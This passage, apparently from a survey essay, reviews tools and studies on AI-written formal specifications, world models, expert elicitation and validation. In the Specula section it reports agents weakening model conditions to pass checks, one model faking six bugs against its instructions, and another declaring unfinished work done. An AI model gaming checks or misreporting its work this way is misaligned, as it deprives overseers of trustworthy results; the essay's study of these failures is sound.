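*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz et al., 2026) reports much lower scores. Across 30 language models and 205 specifications, the best result for syntax was 26.6% of runs, and the best for passing TLC was 8.6%. The tasks differ, since these models worked from plain-language descriptions, while SysMoBench provides source code. Both studies found that valid syntax is a poor guide to whether a formal model behaves correctly.

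### Checking models against the code

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, present a tool that addresses these failures by making agents test their models against the real system. The agents work in a loop:

1. They collect invariants from the code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and cite evidence for each one.
2. They write a TLA+ model that includes only the details relevant to those invariants.
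3. They record runs of the real code and check that the model allows them.
4. They run TLC to check that the model does not also allow illegal states.
5. When TLC finds a violation, they try to make the real system fail in the same way. If it does, they have found a bug. If not, they go back and look for the mistake in the model or the invariant.

The agents need both the third and fourth steps because a model that allows everything would match every recorded run. One agent was repairing a model of Kudu, a storage system in which a leader sends log entries to other servers. The agent let every incoming message overwrite the end of a server's log, and the model then matched the recorded runs perfectly. But a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed. TLC caught the error because such an erasure broke the invariant that servers never disagree about committed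 entries. In the correct repair, a message overwrites only entries that conflict with the leader's.

Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with two simpler set-ups on five systems: the coding agent Claude Code on its own, and Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools.

| Set-up | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
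| The same, with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The official tools made little difference because the agent already knew TLA+ but lacked feedback from the running system. Even with that feedback, Specula running on a weak model, Haiku 4.5, often declared the task finished when it was not.

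Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The median system took 3.7 hours and cost $57, whereas the researchers had earlier spent months writing such models by hand. Outside developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them, which is stronger evidence than Specula's perfect benchmark scores because the same team built the tool and the benchmark.

These results give Patterson's third step mixed support. Agents made mistakes throughout, and Specula had to repair its models of all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36 of them. But agents could also recover many of a team's unwritten rules from its records. For example, Raft normally requires servers to save an entry to disk before they treat it as committed, but MongoDB, a widely used database, can be set to skip this wait to run faster. The agents found this exception in MongoDB's revision history and wrote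 a weaker invariant that allows it. About 74% of Specula's invariants cited bug reports, proposed changes or security advisories, and only 20% cited documentation or reference literature.

The tests also show that the tension between strict rules and easy changes is a practical problem. Agents often weaken a model's conditions to make it pass a check. Specula lets them revise an invariant only if they show from the code or its history that the invariant was wrong. Despite this rule, the weaker Sonnet 4.6 faked six bugs by forcing illegal states into the running system, which its instructions prohibited. A tool for changing frames could require similar evidence, but it should probably also prevent agents from changing some rules at all.

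Specula requires a program that it can run. The programme's planned firewall would need models of internet protocols, which engineers define in written standards. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts TLA+ models from these standards. Engineers cannot run a document, but they could record how existing implementations of the protocol behave and compare the model with those recordings. Models of a power grid are harder to check, because engineers can compare them with past measurements but cannot cause a blackout to test whether a predicted failure is real.

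### Do people need to look inside?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that formal text is easy to produce. They argue that a model is useful only if it serves a purpose that people can check without inspecting the model itself. If it does, in their view, its internal workings do not matter. An AI could answer questions about the model in ordinary language, so nobody would need to read it.

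Patterson replies that this misses much of the point of formal models, whether or not it is technically feasible. Good models help people deduce, predict and ask what would happen if something changed. Building them also forces people to sharpen their ideas and makes those ideas easier to share. Someone who leaves all of this to an AI loses ability and control.

This reply is mainly about what people would lose, and someone who only wants a working power grid could accept that loss. Specula also shows that the rival view can work well for finding bugs. Developers of libgomp, a library for running programs on several processor cores at once, asked the Specula team to check a proposed change. After about six hours of computing, Specula had found a bug in the change and a deadlock that had been in the library for at least five years. People then spent an hour and a half confirming both. A developer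 does not have to understand the TLA+ model to confirm a bug, because each one comes with a test that makes the real program fail.

One test can prove a bug report, but the programme's certificates claim that something will never go wrong, which no number of tests can prove. That claim depends on what the model includes. If an AI reported that vaccination eventually ends the outbreak in the epidemic model, the listener would have no reason to suspect that the model left out waning immunity. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that Specula's models may differ from the code in ways that nobody has noticed.

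People who rely on a certificate therefore need a way to examine the model, but they cannot read hundreds of thousands of lines. As a compromise, a strict frame lets them read and discuss a short list of rules, while a type checker ensures that everything else follows those rules.

### Flight data under a changing schema

Patterson demonstrates the approach on DB1B, a database of airline journeys. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes it every quarter as three tables. A *ticket* covers a whole itinerary, a *market* covers one direction of travel, and a *coupon* covers a single flight. Each coupon links directly to both a market and a ticket, and each market links to a ticket.

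Patterson has the AI start with a loose schema, rather than work out a suitable one and import everything in one go. The one-step approach might give a good result, but the user would learn little from it. The loose schema contains the three tables and their links, and treats every other column as plain text. The AI then imports the data, and the type checker, which does not use AI, reports any row that links to a market or ticket that does not exist.

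The next step is to look for stricter rules. Each ticket contains markets and each market contains coupons, so both routes from a coupon to a ticket should lead to the same one. Patterson writes this rule as an equation, in which the semicolon means "then":

MktID ; ItinID = ItinID

On the left, the software follows a coupon to its market and then to the market's ticket, while on the right it follows the coupon's direct link. In a made-up example with four coupons, ticket T1 is a return trip between Boston and Denver with a stop in Chicago on the way out, and T2 is a one-way trip from Denver to Seattle.

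| Coupon | Flight | Market | Ticket through the market | Direct ticket link | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Boston–Chicago | M1 | T1 | T1 | Yes |
| C2 | Chicago–Denver | M1 | T1 | T1 | Yes |
| C3 | Denver–Boston | M2 | T1 | T1 | Yes |
| C4 | Denver–Seattle | M3 | T2 | T1 | **No** |

The loose schema accepts all four rows, because every market and ticket they mention exists. Once the user adds the equation, the checker rejects C4. Its report could look like this:

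```
Rule:    MktID ; ItinID = ItinID
Fails:   C4
         MktID ; ItinID  gives  T2
         ItinID          gives  T1
```

The report shows that two links disagree, but not which one is wrong. The error could be in C4's direct link, C4's market, or the ticket that M3 belongs to. Another of Patterson's rules helps narrow this down by requiring every ticket to have at least one market and every market to have at least one coupon. Moving C4 to M1 or M2 would leave M3 with no coupons, and moving M3 to T1 would leave T2 with no markets. Changing C4's direct link to T2 is the only one of these repairs that satisfies both rules. It is still only the most likely repair, since M3 and T2 might themselves be mistakes.

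When the equation holds for all the data, the direct link is redundant. Patterson suggests deleting that column and calculating the ticket through the market when needed, which saves space and prevents future inconsistencies. But if an agent deleted the column before checking it, C4 would silently end up on T2 and the evidence of a problem would be gone.

Patterson reports that language models are good at suggesting plausible rules, and that many but not all of these hold when the checker tests them, though the essay gives no figures. A rule can also pass the test without being sensible. In the four rows above, every ticket includes a flight from Denver. A checker would confirm this, but making it a permanent rule would cause the next batch of tickets to be rejected. Someone who knows the airline business has to decide which patterns are real rules and which are coincidences.

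The user can also replace plain text with stricter types. For example, a year should be a whole number, and a distance should not be negative. The data uses 0 or 1 to record whether a ticket is a return. The checker would accept these as ordinary numbers, so recognising that they mean no and yes takes some common sense.

The last change is larger. Each table repeats airport details, such as country and state, in separate columns, so Patterson asks the AI to create a table of airports and link the others to it. The coupon and market tables each get two links, for origin and destination, and the ticket table gets one, for origin.

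This change can reveal errors that the old schema hid. Suppose one row places Boston's airport in Massachusetts and another places it in Maine. Both are valid text, so the old schema accepts them. In the new schema the airport has only one state, so someone has to resolve the conflict. A mapping between the schemas can also help check the change. If it defines the old "origin state" column as "the state of the origin airport", the software can rebuild the old tables from the new ones and compare them with the originals. Any difference shows where the AI lost or altered data.

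Patterson says that working demonstrations back these examples but that the technology is still under development. The aim is a tool that feels like a spreadsheet and is as reliable as a database. So far the case shows that the method can work on tidy public data, but not how much time it saves or how many errors its users miss.

### Typed holes

The flight-data checker works on complete rows, but people and agents also need help while a model is unfinished. Another project in the interface strand comes from the University of Michigan. According to Longterm Wiki, it is titled *Safeguarded Collaboration with AI Agents in a Type-Theoretic Computational Environment* and led by Cyrus Omar, Andrew Blinn and Thomas Porter. Omar's group makes Hazel, a programming editor designed around **typed holes**.

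A typed hole marks a missing part of a program and records what kind of thing belongs there. Most programming tools treat an unfinished program as an error, but Hazel can still check the rest of the program and run the parts that do not depend on the hole.

The same idea would suit the models in this programme. Suppose an epidemiologist adds vaccination to the epidemic model but has not yet decided where vaccinated people go:

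```
vaccination : S → ?
```

The software records that the hole must be filled by a place, so it can offer S, I, R and V and reject the name of another transition. An agent could receive the same information, and the editor could let it fill the hole but not change the rest of the model. A person would then review one small decision instead of a whole new file.

Omar's group has tested part of this idea on ordinary programs. In *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024), Blinn, Omar and colleagues had a language model fill holes in small web applications. They varied whether it received definitions of the relevant types, descriptions of available functions, and error messages from the type checker. Type definitions helped the most. The experiment measured whether the finished code passed its tests, which is easier to judge than whether a world model matches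 the world.

The Michigan project does not appear to have published an experiment with formal world models, or details of what its agents may see and edit. Typed holes would still leave the hardest choice to people. An agent could send vaccinated people to R, where the recovered are, and the type checker would accept it because R is a place. But vaccinated people belong there only if vaccination and infection give the same immunity, which someone who knows the disease has to judge.

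## Turning experts' unwritten knowledge into models

A typed hole shows where a model needs an expert's judgement, but someone still has to get that judgement from the expert. **Elicitation** means drawing out what people know or want so that someone can write it formally. Authoring is the formal writing itself, and aggregation is combining the views of people who disagree. For example, asking a logistics manager what happens to vaccines that get too warm is elicitation, and turning the answer into a Petri net is authoring. If the manager and the quality department want different temperature limits, settling on one is aggregation.

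In practice elicitation and authoring alternate, because a half-finished model often shows what to ask next.

### What the records leave out

Specula's agents could recover many of a software team's unwritten rules from bug reports and revision histories, but supply-chain planners leave much less of a written record. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports on more than 100 interviews held during 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. The companies' systems record orders, stock and inspections, but seldom how a planner weighed a trade-off, interpreted a risk or decided that a rule could be relaxed. Some of this logic is in spreadsheets and macros, and much of the rest is only in people's heads.

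*AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reports, from its first 35 or so interviewees, that planners often override their software's forecasts because they know things it does not take into account. For example, they know that one market always forecasts too much of a certain product, that a factory's time to switch between products differs from the figure in the planning system, and that demand during Covid still distorts the forecasts. The records show each override but not the reason for it, so an AI that learned from them could not tell a sound correction from a mistake.

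Software can also use process mining to derive Petri nets automatically from a company's data. Adrián Puerto Aubel, an Oxford researcher working with HASH, mentions this as one of the attractions of Petri nets in HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). It should work well for the ordinary route of a delivery, which appears in the data thousands of times. It should work less well for rare exceptions, because the data contains few examples of them and usually doesn't record the reasons for them. HASH found the gap most acute in responding to disruptions and allocating scarce supplies, and has favoured pilots in areas where the decision logic is clearer. That is sensible for a first pilot, but it postpones the cases where experts' knowledge is hardest to elicit.

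In April 2025 HASH was also developing a tool to capture the context of unexpected decisions. Asking a planner about an override the day it happens should give a better answer than asking months later.

HASH sells software that addresses these problems, and it does not report how many interviewees described each one. Still, Pickering's examples are specific enough for a company to check against its own planning data.

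### A delivery model with a missing branch

One of HASH's proposed applications is the transport of medicines that must stay cold. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company ships 100 batches of vaccine a month that must stay between 2 and 8°C. An AI reads the company's process chart and builds a Petri net with ten steps, from packing to receipt, in which each batch is a token. All 100 batches arrive on time.

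A logistics manager looks at the net and says that about 8 batches in 100 get too warm on the way. Quality specialists assess each of these, then release half of them late and destroy the other half. To include this, the net needs a new place called quarantine, with one transition into it from transport and two transitions out.

| Outcome | Ten-step model | With the manager's branch |
|---|---|---|
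| On time | 100 | 92 |
| Late | 0 | 4 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the company guarantees hospitals 95 batches by the end of each month. In the first model it has 5 batches to spare, but in the second it is 3 short. A correct proof about the first model would not protect the hospitals from this shortfall, just as with the epidemic model that left out waning immunity. The 4 late batches would bring the total to 96, so a guarantee with a later deadline might hold. The interviewer therefore also has to ask how late those batches arrive.

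A model can satisfy a safety rule simply because the conditions the rule covers never occur in it. HASH wants the system never to deliver a batch that has failed or still needs assessment. The ten-step model satisfies this rule because no batch in it ever gets warm, so none fails or needs assessment.

The figure of 8 is also an average. If each batch has an independent 8% chance of getting too warm, 95 or more arrive on time in only about 18% of months. A reserve of 3 batches covers the average shortfall but raises this to just 59%. Passing 99% requires a reserve of 10, refilled every month. Even that may be too small if one broken refrigeration unit warms a whole lorry-load, so the interviewer should ask whether batches tend to get warm one at a time or together.

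Shipments like these carry temperature monitors, whose readings are a better source for the 8% than the manager's memory. The manager's main contribution is the branch, which the process chart left out.

### From a conversation to a Petri net

HASH's tool for building such models is Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets. Its older simulation software used BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. According to HASH's *Process Mapping* (2025), the company moved to Petri nets because BPMN does not support formal verification. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes how a domain expert works with Petrinaut's AI assistant:

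1. The expert describes the process in ordinary language, as if to a colleague.
2. Before drawing anything, the assistant asks a short set of questions about the main states and events, what the expert wants to measure, and which what-if scenarios to explore.
3. The assistant lays out the places and transitions. It then adds whatever else the process needs, such as a temperature for each batch, random delays, or the probability that a batch fails its assessment.
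4. It reads the editor's error messages and corrects its own code.
5. The expert runs the simulation, changes assumptions, compares the results and edits the net.

Anyone can try this free in a browser. HASH says a working model takes minutes to build instead of days, but cites no trial to support the figure.

When the expert is unsure of something, the assistant can make an educated guess for people to refine later. In the delivery example, it might guess that 2 batches in 100 get too warm. Unless the editor clearly marks that number as a guess, a later reader could mistake it for the expert's knowledge. The error messages in the fourth step reveal faulty code, but not a wrong guess or a missing branch.

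Analysing the model can reveal some gaps, however. ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026), the notebook post on coloured Petri nets, models a company that refills a customer's nitrogen tank. In one version, the company reorders each time the customer has used 8 units. Nitrogen also boils off, and the rule does not count those losses, so the tank can run empty before the count reaches 8. The customer then has no nitrogen to use, so the count stops rising, the company never reorders, and the model is stuck. An interviewer could show this to the company and ask what happens in reality. Perhaps the customer phones to complain, which would be another unwritten rule to add.

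An exhaustive search for such dead ends requires a finite number of states. When tokens carry continuously varying quantities such as temperature, Petrinaut's users must rely on simulation, so it makes sense to look for dead ends in a simple version of the model first.

Users can also export a net from Petrinaut as a JSON file and open it in CatColab, a feature that Topos Institute added in June 2026 and marks as experimental. Tokens in CatColab's Petri nets do not carry data, so a model that tracks the temperature of each batch would probably lose the temperatures in the transfer.

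### Drafting a specification with Brunch

Petrinaut's questions are mostly about how a process works, whereas those in Brunch, another HASH tool, are about what a project should achieve. HASH's *Brunch* describes an AI-guided interview that turns a rough idea into a structured specification in several phases. The right-hand column shows how these phases might apply to the vaccine deliveries.

| Phase | Possible result |
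|---|---|
| Grounding | The project concerns 100 refrigerated batches a month |
| Design | An AI may reroute a shipment or pause it in cold storage |
| Requirements | No hospital receives a batch that is still in quarantine |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 95 batches arrive by the end of the month in 99% of months |

Users install Brunch from the command line, supply a key for Anthropic's AI models and answer the questions in a browser. Brunch stores the project's data in a database on the user's computer, but the interview depends on Anthropic's service. That dependence could be an obstacle for the people HASH interviewed, many of whom worked under strict rules about sending data outside their companies.

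HASH started Brunch's public code repository in March 2026. The repository's description, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Brunch* (2026), recommends Brunch for experimentation only and warns that later versions may not be able to read data from earlier ones. It is also unclear how Brunch's structured text becomes a specification that a proof checker can use. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether "99% of months" is a probability in the model or a target for the company's records.

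Petrinaut and Brunch belong to the same effort as UHURA, HASH's project to give the programme's mathematics a usable interface. UHURA is named after a translator in *Star Trek*. There does not appear to be separate UHURA software to try, so these two tools are the best guide to what the project might produce.

### How much detail to ask for

In *HASH* (2026), ARIA's interview with the company's leaders, Vilkinsons says the hard part of the design is finding the right level of abstraction. A supply chain that looks like a ten-step process may really have 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation policies. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, a batch could take more than a million routes, too many to ask an expert about individually.

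The specification determines which details are worth asking about. Splitting "load the lorry" into five smaller steps in the model would still leave all 100 batches on time, whereas adding the single quarantine branch breaks the stock guarantee. An interviewer could ask what has gone wrong at each step, put rough numbers into the model, and follow up only on the answers that change the result. A misprinted label on one batch in 10,000 hardly affects the stock guarantee, but it matters a great deal if the specification is that no patient ever receives the wrong medicine.

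The nitrogen example grows in a similar way. The simplest net has no timing, so it can show that the tank might run dry but not how often. The next version gives each delivery a random journey time that averages six hours. The formula for these times is convenient but implies that about 8% of journeys take less than half an hour, which a dispatcher would immediately recognise as wrong. A later version uses more realistic times. Showing experts a rough model early lets them object to something definite, which many people find easier than describing their work from scratch.

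Different users also need to see different amounts of detail. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, wants non-technical people to be able to work without facing "a thousand knobs and checkboxes", while specialists can still reach the underlying controls. Petrinaut supports models inside models, so a planner could see delivery as a single box, which a quality specialist could open. But the person who approves the stock guarantee might never open the box that contains the 8%, so the interface would have to show that number outside the box.

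Vocabulary also causes misunderstandings, even among the programme's own teams. Morinan says it can take a while to discover that two people mean completely different things by "model" or "specification". To a machine-learning engineer a model is often a neural network, while to a planner it may be a spreadsheet that forecasts demand. In drug manufacturing, a specification usually means the quality limits for a product, not a statement about the behaviour of a whole system. HASH's *Research* lists a partial remedy, an open registry of definitions called SemType that both people and AI agents can refer to. But a registry only helps if someone notices that a word needs defining, which is easy to miss with a phrase as familiar as "on time", even though a batch can reach the hospital on schedule and then spend a week in quarantine.

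### Biases and structured questions

Experts can also be wrong about their own field, often in predictable ways. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two errors that apply here. People judge an event to be more common if examples come to mind easily, so a manager who has just had a bad week may overestimate how many batches get warm. People also stay too close to the first number they hear, which is called anchoring. If an AI assistant suggests 2 in 100 and asks whether that looks right, a manager who would have said 8 may settle for 4. An assistant that makes guesses should therefore ask for the expert's number before showing its own.

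Experts also tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. The IDEA protocol, a structured method for eliciting estimates, counters this by having experts give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The manager might answer 4, 15 and 8 warm batches a month. With 4 warm batches, 96 arrive on time and the guarantee holds, but with 15, only 85 do and it fails. Since the range includes both outcomes, it would be worth checking the temperature records before anyone tries to prove the guarantee.

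In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts answer test questions from their field to which the analyst already knows the answers. The analyst then combines the experts' estimates, giving more weight to those who did well on the test. For the vaccine company, the test questions could come from past shipments.

These methods work best for numbers. They would have improved the manager's 8%, but they wouldn't have prompted anyone to mention quarantine if the interviewer had asked only about journey times. Finding a missing branch depends on good open questions and follow-ups.

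### AI interviewers

Language models can already write reasonable follow-up questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared questions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with those of human interviewers gathering software requirements. With little guidance, the model's questions were about as relevant, clear and informative as the human ones. They were rated higher than the human ones when the researchers directed the model at specific mistakes that interviewers commonly make. Newer models would probably do at least as well, but a highly rated question does not always get a useful answer.

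Structure seems to matter for whole interviews as well. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that free-form chat with a language model often fails to uncover implicit requirements systematically and produces generic questions early on. It proposes building experience from structured interviews into how the model generates questions. Petrinaut's fixed opening topics and Brunch's phases are simpler steps in that direction.

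An interviewer's skill is partly unwritten too. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer for a psychological method in which people report what was in their minds at particular moments. The researchers first told a language model to imitate the method's founder, then worked with the founder to turn the method into explicit criteria. In one test, they gave the AI participants' answers from real interviews and compared its next move with the human expert's. HASH could run the same test on its own interviews if it kept transcripts and the participants agreed. This would show, for instance, whether an AI follows up a passing remark about warm batches.

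*InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation environment for testing AI interviewers, also scores their behaviour, including how well their questions adapt to the answers and how many are unclear or leading. A leading question such as "You quarantine every warm batch, don't you?" encourages the manager to describe the official procedure instead of what people do.

It is harder to test whether an AI can draw out knowledge that nobody has written down. *LLMREI* (2025) tested two interview bots on people playing stakeholders in prepared scenarios, and compared the requirements the bots gathered with a list the researchers had drawn up in advance. This makes omissions easy to count, but the researchers had already put the relevant knowledge into words. In a more realistic test, an AI would interview working planners and build a model from their answers, and the model's predictions would be compared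 with the next few months of deliveries.

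## Checking that a specification says what people meant

Even a careful interview can produce a specification that differs from what the expert meant, and a proof will not expose the difference. **Verification** shows that a system meets its specification, while **validation** checks whether the specification and the world model are right. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, describe this as the difference between building the software right and building the right software, and say that people who use formal methods tend to neglect validation. A machine can check a proof alone, but part of validation always needs human judgement because it compares a formal text with something informal.

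*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title to mean translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. In Lahiri's view, the central difficulty is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Programmers can test code against a specification but have no comparable way to test the specification itself.

### What remains once machines check the proofs

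*AuXSpec* (2026) provides some direct evidence for Ammann's view that the trusted base will concentrate in specifications and assumptions. One author with Lean experience reviewed 300 formal problems about programs without help from AI. The review and later proof attempts confirmed errors in 22 of them, or about 7%.

Fourteen of the errors were in specifications. Review alone found nine of these, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three. In all nine cases that only review caught, someone had already proved a theorem that two versions of the specification agreed, but they agreed because both contained the same mistake.

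Correct proofs leave some specification errors undetected, but attempting a proof can reveal others, as it did for five of the fourteen. If AI agents attempt the proofs, people need to know when one fails, because an agent that quietly adjusts a statement until the proof works removes evidence of a possible specification error.

Ammann's claim also leaves open how large the remaining trusted base will be. Concentrating trust in specifications and assumptions helps only if they stay short while the proofs grow, which is one reason to constrain the frame in which agents write them.

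### A short requirement with two loopholes

Short specifications can be wrong too. Suppose the operator of a pressurised tank requires that every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about the order of events, this is

G(alarm → F shutdown)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A run is one possible history of the system. It satisfies the formula if, whenever there is an alarm, there is a shutdown at the same moment or later.

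A shutdown ten years after the alarm satisfies the formula. A system whose alarm never sounds, perhaps because nobody connected it, also satisfies the formula, which requires nothing until the alarm sounds. Logicians call the formula **vacuously true** in that second case. The vaccine model without a quarantine branch met its safety rule in the same way.

The operator can close the first loophole by adding a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with time bounds and measured quantities. In STL, G(alarm → F[0,10] shutdown) requires a shutdown within ten seconds of an alarm.

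The second loophole requires a separate test, in which software searches the world model for a run where the alarm sounds. Adding "an alarm eventually sounds" to the specification would be a mistake, because it would require an alarm in every run, even those where nothing goes wrong.

Even this test is weak, because an alarm that sounds only when someone presses its test button would pass. The operator can write another rule, G(pressure > 10 → F[0,1] alarm), which requires the alarm to sound within a second whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar.

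| Run | Original | With deadline | With deadline and pressure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure, prompt alarm, shutdown 5 seconds later | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| High pressure, prompt alarm, no shutdown | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High pressure, prompt alarm, shutdown ten years later | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High pressure, no alarm | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
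| Tank shut down from the start and never used | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last run is safe but useless, so the operator also needs a requirement that the tank does its job.

### Can people read formal specifications?

Researchers have often assumed that people can find such problems by reading the formulas. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, recommends STL partly because its expressions are easy to turn into ordinary language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but their own authors.

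They then ran a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. If it wasn't, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

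Participants were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, and this kind of error is dangerous because it lets a flawed specification pass. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who pictures a normal alarm followed by a prompt shutdown would approve the tank's original requirement for the same reason. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

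Practice does not seem to solve the problem. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and neither version made a significant difference.

People do better on single formulas but still make many mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between LTL and English.

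| Group | Errors from LTL to English | Errors from English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without its G, the tank's requirement becomes alarm → F shutdown, which applies only to an alarm at the first moment of the run. If the alarm is silent at that moment, the formula allows anything to happen afterwards.

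People also misread "until". The LTL formula for "the alarm sounds until shutdown" requires a shutdown, but 9 of the 11 later students thought such formulas allowed it never to come. Some people also believed that the alarm has to stop at the shutdown, which LTL does not require. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that belief with the correct reading when introducing its work on putting such misconceptions to practical use.

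### Reviewing what an AI wrote

In those experiments people read formulas from researchers, teachers or other students. More recent work tests people on the job the programme intends for them, which is reviewing what an AI has written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output). They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and experience made no detectable difference.

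One function returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion requires [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. Across the experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took about 123 seconds, while those who accepted it took 97 seconds.

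GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these assertions. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would probably be no better at finding the ones that remain. Rare errors may even be easier to miss, because a reviewer who has just approved fifty good specifications expects the next one to be good too.

Other recent studies are more favourable to AI-written specifications, but they collected readers' opinions without comparing them with known errors, so they don't show how many errors readers miss. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications for real programs and gave the AI-written ones good marks for clarity and accuracy. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that an AI had derived from food-safety regulations and written in Gherkin, a structured form of English. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems.

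The *AuXSpec* reviewer did much better than these averages, but was a researcher who spent long hours on a familiar type of problem, not a typical user. People can evidently find specification errors, but most people will need help.

### Counterexamples

ARIA requested several aids to auditing, including counterexamples. A counterexample is a run that is possible in the world model but violates the specification. For the ten-second deadline, software might return a run in which a valve sticks and the shutdown takes 12 seconds. The engineer can then replace the valve or, if 12 seconds would be safe, relax the deadline.

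Counterexamples therefore reveal faulty systems and specifications that are too strict, but not specifications that are too loose. The tank's original requirement allows a ten-year delay, so the software would report success and return no counterexample.

The evidence on how people use counterexamples comes from a small follow-up by Kaufman and colleagues, in which ten programmers thought aloud. They judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through an example that broke it. But in 14 of the 18 they already suspected a problem and wanted to confirm it. Software that searches for counterexamples without being asked could help people who don't suspect a problem.

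### Sample runs

To detect a loose specification, an engineer has to look at runs that it allows. Ordinary simulation is a poor way to choose them. If the tank's alarm sounds on one day in 1,000, 100 simulated days have about a 90% chance of containing no alarm, in which case the engineer learns nothing about shutdowns.

One alternative is to write examples before the specification. Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 do this for Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system relate. A specification is too strict if it rejects a positive example, which it should allow, and too loose if it accepts a negative one. For the rule that only students can enrol in courses, GPT-5 wrote one example with an enrolled student and another with an enrolled professor who was not a student. A common wrong answer from the researchers' students, "no professor is enrolled", handles both correctly. Catching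 it would take a third example, with an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student, or who is neither. GPT-5's examples detected many of the wrong specifications that people had written.

Looking for cases on which plausible readings disagree is more efficient. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" would mean that repeats should be removed. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. This is the strongest evidence for any of these aids, although the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

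*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. The software keeps all formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the user's answers so far. It then picks two, constructs a run that satisfies one but not the other, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable, so each answer eliminates at least one formula.

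Their example is a robot that must deliver each object it picks up. Under one reading, the robot may pick up a second object before delivering the first, and under the other it may not. The sequence pickup, pickup, delivery is therefore allowed only under the first reading. For the tank, the similar question is whether one shutdown can answer two alarms. An operator would probably say yes, whereas the robot's user says no to the corresponding question about the robot. The English sentence "every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown" allows either answer.

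In tests on 36 target formulas, the software found every one when it compared all the candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. It needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten examples. But a simulated user answered the questions and never made a mistake. Since the software discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, a single wrong answer eliminates the right formula. The robot example took 16 answers in all, and someone who is right 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting them all right. A practical tool would therefore have to repeat some questions or tolerate a few inconsistent answers.

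The software also considers only formulas about the events it has been given. If those events are "alarm" and "shutdown", no sequence of questions can lead to the rule about pressure.

### Translation back into plain language

An AI can also translate a formula back into English for a domain expert to check. This should catch a wrong number or the wrong piece of equipment, but subtler errors can disappear in the translation. For example, the faulty formula alarm → F shutdown, which is missing its "always", translates naturally as "if the alarm sounds, a shutdown eventually follows", and the operator would approve that sentence. The operator would reject an exact translation, such as "if the alarm is already sounding at the start, a shutdown follows at some point, and otherwise anything may happen".

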